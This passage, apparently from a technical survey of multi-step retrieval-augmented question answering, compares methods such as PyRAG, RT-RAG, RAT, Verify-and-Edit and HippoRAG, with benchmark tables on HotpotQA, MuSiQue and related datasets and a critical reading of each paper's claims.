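The first two lines find the company and store its name in the variable `maker`. Python then replaces `{maker}` with the stored name, so the second query contains the name Mack Rides. As long as the planner uses the variable, the query can't contain a phrase such as "this author" instead of a name, the failure that Zhu and colleagues found. The last call gives the answerer no passages, only the facts the program has collected, followed by the original question word for word.

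Running a program also produces signals that free text does not. If the code crashes, PyRAG sends the code and the error message back to the planner, which can try again up to three times. If the answerer replies "unknown", PyRAG repeats that search with ten passages instead of five. In a sample of 100 HotpotQA questions, PyRAG used code repair on about 5% of questions and the wider search on about 20%. It made 3.7 model calls per question on average, compared with one for plain RAG.

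Shi, Xie and colleagues ran each method with the same models, retriever and copy of Wikipedia. The table gives exact-match scores with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. PopQA contains single-fact questions, and Bamboogle contains 125 multi-step questions.

| Exact match (%), Qwen2.5-72B | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 19.7 | 30.6 | 20.6 | 5.5 | 17.6 |
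| Plain RAG | 33.2 | 36.8 | 30.4 | 10.6 | 21.6 |
| Self-Ask | 41.4 | 48.2 | 32.5 | 11.8 | 26.1 |
| IRCoT | 44.6 | 50.9 | 35.8 | 14.2 | 28.3 |
| ITER-RETGEN | 43.4 | 50.5 | 40.2 | 13.8 | 33.6 |
| PyRAG | 45.5 | 52.0 | 44.4 | 16.9 | 45.5 |

On MuSiQue, one search roughly doubles the score of direct answering, from 5.5% to 10.6%. IRCoT adds 3.6 points and PyRAG another 2.7, but PyRAG still misses five questions out of six. PopQA questions need only one fact, yet IRCoT gained 11.4 points there, about three times its gain on MuSiQue. Following a chain of facts can't explain that gain, so some of the benefit of repeated searching must come from something else, perhaps the extra passages or a second attempt after a failed query.

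The gaps between methods also look too regular. PyRAG's lead over IRCoT is 0.9 points on PopQA, 8.6 on 2WikiMultihopQA, 2.7 on MuSiQue and 17.2 on Bamboogle, and each of these leads is exactly the same with a 7-billion-parameter model. Separate runs of two such different models would normally give more varied gaps. The code is public, and the size of PyRAG's lead needs an independent rerun before anyone relies on it.

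With the smaller models, some of PyRAG's lead also comes from its planner, a version of Qwen2.5-7B specialised for code. Replacing it with the general version lowered exact match by 6.9 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and 1.8 on HotpotQA. Without those points, PyRAG would score slightly below ITER-RETGEN on 2WikiMultihopQA and slightly below IRCoT on HotpotQA. The code model had no such advantage under plain RAG, so Shi, Xie and colleagues conclude that it helps only when the task is to write a program.

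PyRAG's three roles can also be trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the trained version averaged 39.2% on the four multi-step benchmarks, compared with 38.9% for ReSearch, one of the trained search agents covered in a later section. On MuSiQue, the trained version scored 20.7%, while the untrained system scored 16.9% with a model ten times the size.

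### What still goes wrong in PyRAG

Shi, Xie and colleagues sorted 100 wrong HotpotQA answers by cause. In about half, the search had not returned the needed evidence. The next most common causes were errors carried forward from an uncertain intermediate answer, then the answerer declining to give a final answer. Program errors caused only about 5%. One figure caption in the paper attributes about 95% of failures to the answerer, but this seems to include everything that was not a program error. The main text and the discussion of limitations both name missing evidence as the largest cause.

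A wider search can't fix most of these cases, because PyRAG only widens a search when the answerer returns "unknown". If the search returns a plausible passage about the wrong thing, the answerer gives a wrong name and the program continues. An "unknown" answer can also cause an error. For a question about the 2001 population of the city that contains Kirton End, a village in Lincolnshire, the answerer couldn't find the city even after the wider search, and the program put the word "unknown" into the next query as though it were a place name. The search returned a population of 12,790 for an unrelated place, which became the final answer.

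Variables do not rule out drift either. Another question is what else can control the program that the Apple Remote was designed for. PyRAG correctly identified the program as Front Row, but the planner had written "iTunes" into the next search instead of using the variable. Because PyRAG records each query and stored value, the faulty line is easier to find than it would be in a long paragraph of reasoning.

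Some failures happened after every earlier step had worked. When a question asked whether Northwestern University and Middlebury College are both private, the program had stored "yes" for each, but the answerer still replied "No". Python could have combined the two values without that risk. In another example, Python subtracts Virginia Bruce's birth year, 1910, from the year of the film *Let Freedom Ring*, 1939, to find that she was 29. But under the published instructions, the planner may not parse the answerer's replies and must end with a call to the answerer, so the second program seems to come from a different version of the system.

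The planner also writes the whole program before the first search. PyRAG can fill in names as it finds them and repair a program that crashes, but it cannot detect a wrong plan. Some programs contain only one search for a question that needs several. These programs run without error, so the repair step never starts.

### Drift, early commitment and late stopping

A loop that chooses each query from the previous step can drift away from the question. Shi, Yang and colleagues give an example in which Self-Ask tries the question about the roe deer novel's author, on which question splitting failed earlier. Self-Ask found Felix Salten, then asked for the title of his famous novel, which the question didn't need. It next asked where Salten was born and answered "Pest, Austria-Hungary", but the question was about his home city, Vienna. Each follow-up was reasonable, but nothing tied it to the original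 question.

RT-RAG decides how to break down a question before it searches. The model lists what the question asks for, which entities it names, and which ones must be found. It then splits the question into two parts, and splits those again if necessary, until each remaining part needs a single search. RT-RAG answers the resulting tree of questions from the bottom up, putting each answer into the question above or beside it that depends on it. For example, if an earlier answer is Felix Salten, "What was the home city of [answer]" becomes a search for Felix Salten's home city.

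Because one bad split can ruin the tree, RT-RAG has the model write five trees and uses one with the most common combination of depth and number of questions. Two trees that match on both may still contain different questions. At the lowest level, RT-RAG also samples several answers to each question and keeps the most frequent, and it rewords queries that return too little.

RT-RAG can change its reasoning tree when a search fails. For a question that depends on the continent where the boxer Ulises Solís was born, it first searched for his birthplace and found nothing, so it dropped that step and searched for the continent directly. This gave North America, which led to the navigator John Cabot and then to his son Sebastian, the correct answer. PyRAG would have carried "unknown" into the next query after the failed search.

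With GPT-4o-mini, RT-RAG reached 41.5% exact match on MuSiQue and 63.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA. The best competing scores, both from versions of Zhu and colleagues' ChainRAG, were 38.5% and 52.0%. Each test used only 200 questions, so RT-RAG led by 22 questions on 2WikiMultihopQA but by only six on MuSiQue, which could easily be chance. In further tests with Qwen2.5-14B, allowing trees of depth two instead of one raised exact match on 2WikiMultihopQA by 16 points. Removing any one of the vote among trees, the repeated sampling or the rewording lowered scores by at most 3 points on any dataset, so most of the benefit seems to come from splitting the question.

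In *SEARCH-R*, Fu, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue that prompting gives too little control over how a model splits a question, so they train an 8-billion-parameter model to do the splitting. They used only splits that had led to correct answers as training examples. On MuSiQue with GPT-4o-mini, removing the trained splitter lowered exact match from 45.0% to 40.5%.

The model can also commit to a wrong answer too early. If the first search for the Lost Gravity question returns an article on a similar coaster, and the model writes down that coaster's builder, the next search will find good evidence about the wrong company. Li and colleagues argue that IRCoT and ReAct are prone to this because they start reasoning before they have gathered enough evidence, and later steps amplify an early mistake.

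Before its first reasoning step, the PAR²-RAG system uses a planner to write several searches that cover different parts of the question, then pools the best passages from all of them. A model writes an answer from the pool, and a second model, the controller, judges whether the evidence is sufficient. If not, the controller writes a new query, the system adds the retrieved passages to the pool, and the loop repeats.

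Like a single search, the broad first stage can't supply the name Mack Rides. It lowers the chance that one misleading passage sets the direction of the search, and the loop then finds the missing name. With GPT-4.1, PAR²-RAG answered 61.5% of MuSiQue questions correctly, compared with 49.8% for IRCoT and 43.2% for ReAct. These scores are far above those in the PyRAG table partly because Li and colleagues searched only about 20,000 documents and had a language model judge the answers instead of requiring an exact match.

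Running the loop without the broad first stage gave 51.6%, so that stage added about 10 points. This fits the early-commitment explanation, which Li and colleagues present as a hypothesis, but the extra searches also bring in more evidence. The gain was much smaller with newer models, at 1.1 points when o3 wrote the final answers and 3.1 points when GPT-5.2 did all the work with a medium amount of reasoning.

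PAR²-RAG found every required document for only 46.0% of the MuSiQue questions, compared with 42.0% for IRCoT. Since GPT-4.1 answered 61.5% correctly, some of its correct answers must have come from partial evidence or from memory. The difference in complete evidence was larger on 2WikiMultihopQA, at 72.8% for PAR²-RAG and 62.2% for IRCoT.

A loop of reasoning and search can also run too long, and a model that has already found the answer may abandon it. Yao and colleagues found that allowing ReAct more than seven steps on HotpotQA did not help, and fewer than 1% of its correct answers took all seven. FLARE's score on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, fell once it searched for more than half of its sentences.

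Li and colleagues tested PAR²-RAG with different step limits on 300 questions per dataset. On MuSiQue, accuracy rose from 61.0% with a limit of three steps to 68.0% with seven, then fell to 63.0% with ten. The controller is meant to stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient, but it does not seem to have stopped in time on every question. The best limit also depended on the model and the dataset. When a reasoning model wrote the final answers, accuracy on MuSiQue reached 70.0% at ten steps, while accuracy on FRAMES peaked at seven.

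## How does Retrieval-Augmented Thoughts work, and what did its experiments show?

Retrieval-Augmented Thoughts (RAT) has the model write a complete chain of reasoning without retrieval, then runs a search for each step to correct it. IRCoT and similar methods instead search while building the chain. Wang and colleagues designed RAT in 2024 for long tasks such as programming and planning, where a model's initial reasoning often has roughly the right approach but gets details wrong.

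### Drafting and revising

A run starts with a task prompt $I$. The model $p_\theta$ writes a draft of $n$ steps. Its instructions ask for step-by-step thinking but include no worked examples and no documents:

$$T=\{T_1,T_2,\dots,T_n\}\leftarrow p_\theta(\cdot\mid I)$$

The system then goes through the draft in order. When it reaches step $i$, it has already revised the earlier steps, written $T^\star_{1:i-1}$, while $T_i$ is still as the model drafted it. It builds a search query from the task, the revised steps and the current step:

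$$Q_i=\mathrm{ToQuery}(I,\,T^\star_{1:i-1},\,T_i)$$

ToQuery is either an encoder that turns all this text into a vector or a language model that writes a short search phrase. The search returns passages $R_i$, and the model rewrites its text with those passages in the prompt:

$$T^\star_{1:i}=p_\theta(\cdot\mid I,\,T^\star_{1:i-1},\,T_i,\,R_i)$$

The system appends the next draft step, $T_{i+1}$, and repeats the search and revision until it has revised all $n$ steps. In a planning task, the revised steps are the answer. For programs and essays, the model then writes the full text from them.

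Wang and colleagues say that each round revises only the current step, but the output in their formula is $T^\star_{1:i}$, which includes every step up to $i$. Their revision prompt for writing tasks also includes the whole answer so far, with instructions to fix errors, add missing details or return the text unchanged. They revise step by step partly because revising a whole chain at once can spoil steps that were already right, but a late round of RAT can also spoil an early step.

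Suppose the model's draft answer to the Lost Gravity question says that a Dutch company built the ride, and then that the ride therefore comes from the Netherlands. The first query combines the question with the first step and finds the Lost Gravity article, so the model can replace the Dutch company with Mack Rides. The system then appends the second draft step. Because the new query contains the name Mack Rides, the search can find the company's article, and the model can change the answer to Germany. RAT can therefore recover a missing bridge entity, although the second query still mentions the Netherlands, which may bring in some wrong pages.

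Now suppose the draft has only one step, "Lost Gravity was made in the Netherlands," so the loop runs once. Its search returns the Lost Gravity article, and the model may add that Mack Rides built the ride, but the run ends before any search for Mack Rides. The first draft sets the number of rounds, and the model writes it before reading any documents. IRCoT would have kept searching until the model wrote an answer or reached the step limit.

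### Crafting tables and golden apples

Wang and colleagues' main example is Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and combine them into tools. A crafting table takes four planks, which players must first make from wood. GPT-3.5 included the table in its plans but gave the recipe as four blocks of wood, so a player who follows that plan gets stuck.

The paper's diagram of the method shows a similar repair in a plan for a diamond sword. The draft opens with "Mine 4 planks", which is impossible because trees yield logs. After the first search, the model changes this to mining four logs. The draft's second step is to make a table from planks, but in the second round this step becomes making 12 planks.

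In a longer example, GPT-3.5 had to plan how to get a golden apple, starting with nothing. Without retrieval, its plan made the crafting table from logs, left out the sticks that a pickaxe needs, and combined an apple with a bucket of water. The real recipe is an apple and eight gold ingots. With RAT, the model gave the right ingredients and a sensible route to the gold, from a wooden pickaxe to a stone one to an iron one. Wang and colleagues point out that this plan still smelts iron without first making a furnace. They don't mention that step 4 also uses a crafting table, which no step makes.

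For the same task, Wang and colleagues compared the pages each method found. A single search with the task prompt returned pages on apples, golden apples, enchanted golden apples, the game's enchanting command and golden pickaxes, but nothing on logs, planks, sticks or iron. As in the Lost Gravity example, the search failed because the query names only the end product. RAT found a page for each of the plan's 13 steps.

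Most of the names that made those searches possible probably came from the model's memory. GPT-3.5 had learned in training that a Minecraft player needs logs, pickaxes and iron ore, so the searches mostly had to correct recipes and quantities. A model that has never read about Lost Gravity would start without that kind of outline.

### How many searches and calls it takes

Single-shot retrieval needs one search and one call to the model. RAT needs $n$ searches, one call for the draft and $n$ for the revisions. In programming tasks, the system uses the draft as the query, so the total is $n+1$ calls. In planning and writing tasks, a separate call writes each query, so the total is $2n+1$. Programs and essays need further calls to write out the final text.

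A 13-step plan therefore takes 13 searches and 27 model calls. Each revision also repeats the steps before it, so the amount of generated text grows faster than the number of calls. If every round rewrites everything so far, the 13 revisions produce 1 + 2 + … + 13 = 91 steps of text.

Wang and colleagues presented a later version of the paper at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop, with the same scores and some timings. On writing tasks, RAT took 18.45 seconds, compared with 17.37 for a single search that retrieved five documents and 3.59 for chain-of-thought without search. They concluded that RAT is about as efficient as ordinary RAG. However, they say they capped RAT at five searches, and their golden apple plan lists 13 retrieved pages. A plan of that length would take considerably longer than the timed essays.

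### The scores

The models in these experiments are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. HumanEval is a set of 164 Python problems, and the score is the share that the model solves with its first program. GSM-Hard is GSM8K with larger numbers. The Minecraft score is the share of plans that a text simulator of the game could carry out, over 100 tasks.

| Score (%) | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | RAG, one document | RAG, five documents | RAT |
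|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, GPT-4 | 57.32 | 54.87 | 61.10 | 62.80 | 69.33 |
| HumanEval, GPT-3.5 | 50.49 | 47.31 | 50.61 | 45.49 | 59.27 |
| HumanEval, CodeLlama-7B | 33.78 | 27.86 | 37.50 | 38.90 | 39.57 |
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 65.85 | 63.82 | 61.81 | 61.81 | 71.36 |
| GSM-Hard, GPT-3.5 | 51.26 | 44.72 | 51.26 | 56.78 | 67.34 |
| Minecraft plans, GPT-4 | 19.33 | 49.33 | 31.00 | 33.00 | 76.67 |

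RAT has the best score in every row, but its lead varies widely. With CodeLlama-7B, a small coding model, it beat the better version of plain RAG by about one problem out of 164. Wang and colleagues ran three models on four programming benchmarks, and RAT did worse than answering directly in two of the twelve combinations.

The mathematics results are hard to attribute to retrieval. The document collection held 452,000 snippets from programming notebooks, and the model solved each problem by writing a Python program. A school mathematics problem already states every number the solver needs, so the notebooks can't have supplied a missing fact. Plain RAG lowered the GSM8K score by four points. RAT raised it by 5.5 points, but that is 11 problems out of about 200 and could be chance. RAT's lead of 32 problems on GSM-Hard is more convincing.

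RAT's largest gain by far was in planning, from 19.33% to 76.67%. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step was enough to reach 49.33%, about half of that gain. RAT's searches and revisions together account for the other 27 points. Wang and colleagues did not test a planner that writes a chain of thought and then searches once, so it is unclear how many of those points depend on searching at every step.

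The abstract gives relative gains, which look larger than differences in percentage points. Its 13.63% gain in programming is for GPT-4 alone, whose average score over the four benchmarks rose 8.1 points, from 59.45% to 67.55%. The relative gains for GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-7B were 9.17% and 7.35%.

RAT's gain in mathematics is 16.96% in the paper's abstract but 18.44% in its main text because the two figures use different baselines. RAT averaged 69.35% on the two mathematics sets, a relative gain of 18.44% over direct answering (58.56%) and 16.96% over the five-document version of RAG (59.30%). In the mathematics column of the results, each percentage compares a method with the row above it, although the caption describes them all as gains over direct answering.

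The remaining two headline figures, 19.2% for writing and 42.78% for planning, are percentage increases in TrueSkill ratings. TrueSkill ranks players from their match results, and here each match was a person's choice between two outputs. Only differences between ratings are meaningful because the starting value of 25 is arbitrary, so a rating that is 19.2% higher has no clear interpretation. The win rates are easier to interpret. RAT's essays won 81.01% of their comparisons and direct answers won 46.67%, on three kinds of writing prompt with three variants each.

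### What the ablations isolate

An ablation removes or changes one part of a system to see how much that part contributes. Wang and colleagues ran two on HumanEval and on HumanEval+, which has the same 164 problems with about 80 times as many tests. The scores match those of GPT-3.5, and this table combines the two experiments:

| Solved on the first try (%) | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
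| Chain-of-thought, no search | 47.3 | 41.7 |
| One search with the task as the query | 50.6 | 48.2 |
| One search with the whole draft as the query | 53.9 | 51.3 |
| Search and revision all at once | 57.3 | 54.9 |
| RAT, step by step | 59.2 | 56.3 |

RAT differs from simpler ways of checking a draft by revising it step by step, but this order contributes little on HumanEval. Revising everything at once already gains 10.0 of the 11.9 points that RAT gains over chain-of-thought, and the remaining 1.9 points are three problems out of 164. Chain-of-thought is also a low baseline, since it scored below direct answering, which reached 50.5%. Compared with direct answering, the all-at-once version gains 6.8 points and RAT gains 8.8.

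The 3.4-point gap between the third and fourth rows is puzzling, because Wang and colleagues describe the two methods in nearly the same terms. Perhaps the fourth method searches separately for each step of the draft, while the third runs a single search for the whole draft. If so, splitting the query helped more than revising in order did.

A more serious gap is that the experiments did not test a version of RAT that revises the draft $n$ times without any documents. Programmers often find mistakes by rereading their code, and a model may too, so some of RAT's gain could come from the extra passes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) came closest to this control in *RATT*, a paper about a successor to RAT. They ran RAT with GPT-3.5 and no document library on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. RAT solved 9.0% of the puzzles, compared with 7.6% for direct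 answering. Revision alone barely helped there, which suggests that RAT's gain comes from retrieval, though an arithmetic puzzle is a poor stand-in for programming.

The library could also have contained solutions to the test problems, so Wang and colleagues removed snippets that matched or closely resembled them. They then trained a version of CodeLlama on the library, which lowered its HumanEval score from 40.85% to 29.02%, while RAT raised it to 45.73%. This is only weak evidence that no solutions remained, because training on miscellaneous notebooks can damage a model in many ways, and a near-copy of a solution would still help if it appeared in the prompt.

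Both ablations use programming problems that a short function can solve. The order of revision should matter more in Minecraft, where each step depends on items made in earlier steps, but Wang and colleagues did not run the ablation on planning.

### Does it produce multi-step reasoning?

Wang and colleagues did not test RAT on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue or any other set of multi-step questions, though the paper's title, which says that RAT elicits context-aware reasoning, could easily be read as a claim about such questions. They do compare Minecraft planning to answering questions from several documents. They did not compare RAT with IRCoT, and they dismiss IRCoT and other earlier methods as using a single query, but IRCoT searches again with each sentence it writes.

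The instruction to think step by step, not retrieval, elicits the chain of thought, and it does so before any search. In the experiments, chain-of-thought by itself did worse than direct answering in 10 of the 12 first-try programming comparisons and on both mathematics sets, and it helped a great deal only in planning. The experiments support the claim that searching with a draft and then revising it can correct the draft's details.

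How well this would carry over to multi-step questions depends on which details the draft gets wrong. Asked for a timeline of the American Civil War, the model wrote that the war began on April 12, 1860, a year too early. A search about the start of the war still finds the right date because the rest of the sentence is correct. Wang and colleagues observe that invented details usually appear in otherwise correct statements like this one.

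A wrong name does more damage because it can misdirect the search, as with FLARE's drafts. *Verify-and-Edit* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about the spouse of the US president born on 4 August 1961, for which the model's first step names John Kennedy as the president. The error is in the bridge entity. RAT's query also includes the original question, which helps, but the wrong name stays in the query.

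### Earlier methods that check a chain

Three methods from 2023 also have the model write its reasoning first and use retrieval to check it. The simplest never changes the reasoning. He, Zhang and Roth (2023), in *Rethinking with Retrieval*, sample several chains for a question, search Wikipedia with every sentence of every chain, and score how well the retrieved text supports each chain. With $P_i$ for the answer of chain $R_i$ and $f_{KB}(R_i)$ for its support, the final answer is

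$$\hat P=\arg\max_{P}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(P_i=P)\,f_{KB}(R_i)$$

This method takes a vote among reasoning chains, giving more weight to those with better support. One example asks whether Aristotle used a laptop. One chain answers yes because it gives the year of his death as 2000, while two others answer no. Wikipedia gives 322 BC, so "no" wins. With GPT-3, accuracy on StrategyQA was 77.73%, against 73.36% for an ordinary majority vote, a difference of ten questions out of 229. The method can only choose among the answers that the model sampled. If every chain names the wrong builder for Lost Gravity, retrieval can't correct the answer to Mack Rides.

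Verify-and-Edit rewrites the reasoning. It samples five reasoning chains and keeps the answer if a majority agree. Otherwise it takes the most consistent chain and turns each sentence into a question. For a sentence that wrongly names Kennedy, the question is "Who is the US president born on 4 August 1961?", which leaves out the wrong name. The model answers each question from the search results, replaces the sentence with that answer, and then answers the original question from the edited chain.

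Unlike Wang and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues tested on multi-step question sets, using a version of GPT-3:

| Exact match (%) | HotpotQA, 250 hard questions | 2WikiMultihopQA, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over five chains, no search | 31.2 | 27.7 |
| Verify-and-Edit with Google | 37.7 | 33.6 |
| Verify-and-Edit with the benchmark's own paragraphs | 56.8 | 37.2 |

The last row uses paragraphs that include the gold passages. On HotpotQA, these paragraphs raised the score by 19 points over Google, though each question came with only two supporting and two misleading paragraphs, cut down to the relevant sentences. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the system still got almost two thirds of the questions wrong. One reason may be that it checks an answer only when the five chains disagree, which Zhao and colleagues estimate happens in about 40% of cases. If most of the chains make the same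 mistake, the system doesn't run a search to check it. RAT avoids this problem by checking every draft, but this takes more computation.

Verify-and-Edit also edits each sentence separately. If the first sentence names the wrong person and the second gives that person's birth year, correcting the first doesn't correct the second. *Chain-of-Knowledge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) was designed to fix this. In its example, the model has to find the birth year of the Argentine actor who directed *El Tio Disparate*, and its first step wrongly names Fernando Birri. The system searches, changes the name to Palito Ortega, and has the model write a new second step using the corrected first step. It then checks the second step and continues this way until the model gives an answer.

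Chain-of-Knowledge therefore already had RAT's main idea of correcting steps in order, and Wang and colleagues cite it but didn't test RAT against it. In one respect it seems better suited to multi-step questions, because it discards the rest of the draft after a correction, whereas RAT appends the next step of the old draft, which the model wrote when it still had the wrong name. Starting afresh also means the first draft doesn't determine the number of rounds.

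Chain-of-Knowledge had only a small measured lead over Verify-and-Edit. On HotpotQA with GPT-3.5, it scored 34.1% exact match with three worked examples in the prompt and 35.4% with six, compared with 31.8% and 34.4% for Verify-and-Edit. These leads can't be credited to the order of correction alone, since Chain-of-Knowledge could also draw on Wikidata and on tables from Wikipedia. They are about the size of the difference that order made in RAT's ablation.

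### Stated limits and successors

Wang and colleagues name three limits of RAT. It depends on how well the underlying model reasons in steps and uses the text in its prompt, so they doubt that it would help a weak model such as GPT-2. The CodeLlama results are consistent with this. RAT also depends on the document collection, since an irrelevant collection doesn't help and a very large one is expensive to maintain and harder to search precisely. Lastly, a list of steps doesn't suit every task. Simple questions may not need the steps, and some hard ones may need a branching structure.

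Zhang and colleagues argue that RAT can get stuck with a poor approach because it refines a single line of thought. In each round, their system, RATT, has the model write several candidate thoughts, searches for documents on each, corrects the candidates and merges them into one, which starts the next round. With GPT-3.5, RATT solved 69.70% of HumanEval problems on the first try, compared with 59.27% for RAT. The RAT score and four of the other baseline scores match Wang and colleagues' to the second decimal, so Zhang and colleagues probably copied them instead of running the methods again, and differences in setup may explain part of the lead. RATT also solved 31.8% of the Game of 24 puzzles, compared with 9.0% for RAT. That test had no library to retrieve from, so the improvement must have come from trying several candidates and refining them over more rounds.

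*RAG-Star* also uses a tree and, like the 2023 methods, uses retrieval as a check. The model proposes sub-questions and answers from its own knowledge, and Monte Carlo tree search explores the more promising branches further. Retrieved text then helps score each sub-question and answer.

Recent papers on multi-step questions have tended to use baselines other than RAT. Fu and colleagues compared SEARCH-R with ITER-RETGEN, ChainRAG, the trained search agent Search-R1, and a combination of IRCoT with a knowledge-graph retriever. *IndexRAG* (2026) uses IRCoT as its iterative baseline, and *RAG-R1* (2025) uses IRCoT and the newer Search-o1. None of the three includes RAT. RATT does, but its tasks are programming, creative writing, arithmetic puzzles and a test of truthfulness. None of these papers reports a RAT score on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA or MuSiQue to compare with IRCoT's.

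## Does organising the documents as a knowledge graph supply the missing steps?

IRCoT, RAT and similar methods look for the bridge entity after the user asks a question. Building a knowledge graph does part of that work in advance. A language model reads every document and records the facts as triples, such as (Lost Gravity, built by, Mack Rides) and (Mack Rides, based in, Germany). Each entity becomes a node, and each relation becomes a link between two nodes. These two triples come from different articles, but both contain Mack Rides, so the graph joins the articles at that node. A search that starts at Lost Gravity can then follow links to the Mack Rides article, even though that article shares little wording with the question.

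### Building and searching a graph in HippoRAG

Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *HippoRAG*, based their design on a theory of human memory in which the hippocampus holds an index of associations and the neocortex holds the memories. To build the graph that serves as its index, the system prompts GPT-3.5 to list the named entities in each passage, then to write triples from the passage and that list, with no fixed set of relations. It uses an encoder to compare node names and links any two whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.8, which helps when two articles spell a name differently. The system also stores a table $P$ of how often each node's phrase occurs in each passage. For 11,656 MuSiQue passages, the graph had 91,729 nodes.

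When a question arrives, the language model picks out its named entities, and the encoder matches each one to the nearest node. HippoRAG then runs Personalized PageRank, a variant of the algorithm behind Google's original ranking of web pages. Imagine a walker who starts at the question's nodes. At every step the walker either follows a random link or, with probability 0.5, jumps back to the start. The share of time $x$ that the walker spends at each node satisfies

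$$x = 0.5\,s + 0.5\,Mx$$

where $s$ spreads the starting probability over the question's nodes and $M$ passes each node's share along its links. HippoRAG gives more starting weight to names that occur in few passages. The score of passage $d$ is then $\sum_i P_{i,d}\,x_i$, the sum over all nodes of the walker's share times the number of mentions.

A toy graph shows how this finds the second hop. Lost Gravity links to Mack Rides and to the Netherlands, where the ride stands, and Mack Rides links to Germany. Solving the equation gives shares of 0.62 for Lost Gravity, 0.18 for Mack Rides, 0.16 for the Netherlands and 0.04 for Germany. If each article mentions its subject and the entities that subject links to once, the Lost Gravity article scores 0.96 and the Mack Rides article 0.22, while an article that mentions only the Netherlands scores 0.16. A single search therefore ranks the Mack Rides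 article second, and articles about unconnected roller coasters score zero, however closely they match the question.

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues compared HippoRAG with ColBERTv2, a strong retriever that uses no graph, on 1,000 questions from each benchmark:

| | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with every gold passage in the top five (%), ColBERTv2 | 16.1 | 37.1 | 59.0 |
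| The same, HippoRAG | 22.4 | 75.7 | 57.9 |
| F1, ColBERTv2 | 26.4 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| F1, HippoRAG | 29.8 | 59.5 | 55.0 |
| F1, IRCoT searching with ColBERTv2 | 30.5 | 45.1 | 58.4 |
| F1, IRCoT searching with HippoRAG | 33.3 | 62.7 | 59.2 |

The gain on 2WikiMultihopQA was very large, but that benchmark suits the method unusually well. Its questions come from Wikidata triples, so a system that extracts triples is partly rebuilding the structure that generated the questions. The graph helped modestly on MuSiQue and did slightly worse than plain search on HotpotQA. HippoRAG roughly matched or beat IRCoT on 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue while costing 10 to 30 times less per question, because it doesn't call the model again after every search.

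The graph returns passages, and the model still has to combine them. On 2WikiMultihopQA, HippoRAG found every gold passage for 75.7% of the questions, but GPT-3.5 gave exactly the right answer to only 46.6%.

Some questions suit a graph better than a loop of searches. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues ask which Stanford professor works on the neuroscience of Alzheimer's disease. Neither condition alone identifies the person, so IRCoT would have to go through many Stanford professors or many Alzheimer's researchers. HippoRAG's random walk starts from both the Stanford and Alzheimer's nodes, and its probability collects at Thomas Südhof, who is linked to each. HippoRAG ranked him first, while ColBERTv2 and IRCoT missed him. This is a small case study, so it doesn't show how often the advantage would appear.

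The walk ignores the labels on the links. In the toy graph, it treats "built by" and "stands in" alike, although only one matters to the question. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues list this as a limitation but trace most of HippoRAG's errors to the earlier step of extracting entities and triples. If GPT-3.5 fails to extract who built Lost Gravity, there may be no link to follow. *From RAG to Memory* (2025) describes a successor, HippoRAG 2, which matches the question to whole triples and passages instead of names alone and has a language model discard irrelevant triples before the walk.

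Well-connected nodes cause a different problem, because a node such as "Germany" may lead to thousands of passages. *Failure Modes in Parametric Graph Retrieval for Multi-Hop Question Answering* reports that performance collapsed on HotpotQA when highly connected distractors filled the prompt. Penalising such nodes reduced the problem but made retrieval worse overall, perhaps because some bridge entities are also well connected.

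### Writing the missing step into the index

IndexRAG also uses shared entities, but it has no graph to search when answering a question. A language model extracts facts and entities from each document. For every entity that occurs in two to ten documents, the model reads the relevant facts from up to five of them and writes "bridging facts" that combine information across documents. These go into an ordinary vector index with the extracted facts. If one document says that Henry Edwards directed the film *Aylwin* and another says that he was born in Weston-super-Mare, the model can write that the director of *Aylwin* was born in Weston-super-Mare. That sentence closely resembles the question "Where was the director of the film Aylwin born?", so a single search can find it.

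This example is the paper's illustration of the idea, and the search it reports for that question went a little differently. The search retrieved one bridging fact that Edwards directed *Aylwin* and another film, and another with his date and place of birth. The model still had to link the two facts, but both were in its prompt, whereas plain RAG had retrieved the film's article and passages about unrelated filmmakers.

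With GPT-4o-mini, *IndexRAG* reports an average F1 of 51.7 over the three benchmarks, compared with 47.1 for plain RAG and 54.1 for HippoRAG 2, which also calls the model while searching. IRCoT alone scored 41.6, below plain RAG, but adding bridging facts raised its score to 55.0. The gains depended heavily on the question type. On 2WikiMultihopQA, bridging facts raised exact match by 5.7 points on questions that follow a chain, but by only 0.2 on questions that require following two chains and then comparing the results.

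The model has to read the bridging facts to get most of the benefit. In an ablation that kept them in the index but removed them from the prompt, F1 fell to within a point of plain RAG. Putting them back added 4.5 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and 5.3 on MuSiQue. The facts also lowered recall of the original passages, from 62.0% to 52.8% on MuSiQue, because they took up places in the top ten.

The gains shrink as chains get longer. On MuSiQue, bridging facts raised F1 by 5.4 points on two-hop questions and 4.5 on three-hop questions, but lowered it by 0.2 on four-hop questions. Each bridging fact centres on one shared entity, and a four-hop chain has three links. The system also allows at most three bridging facts into the prompt, so a longer chain leaves almost no room for an irrelevant one. Writing facts that span whole chains would avoid this, but the number of possible chains grows quickly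 with their length, and the model would have to predict which ones people will ask about. The system also doesn't check the facts against their sources, so an invented connection would enter the index as evidence.

*Anchored Confabulation* (2026) describes a similar limit in a system that does search a graph. The system helped on two-hop MuSiQue questions but increasingly failed on three- and four-hop ones, because its search followed links to a depth of two and often missed longer paths.

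### Wrong answers with the answer in the context

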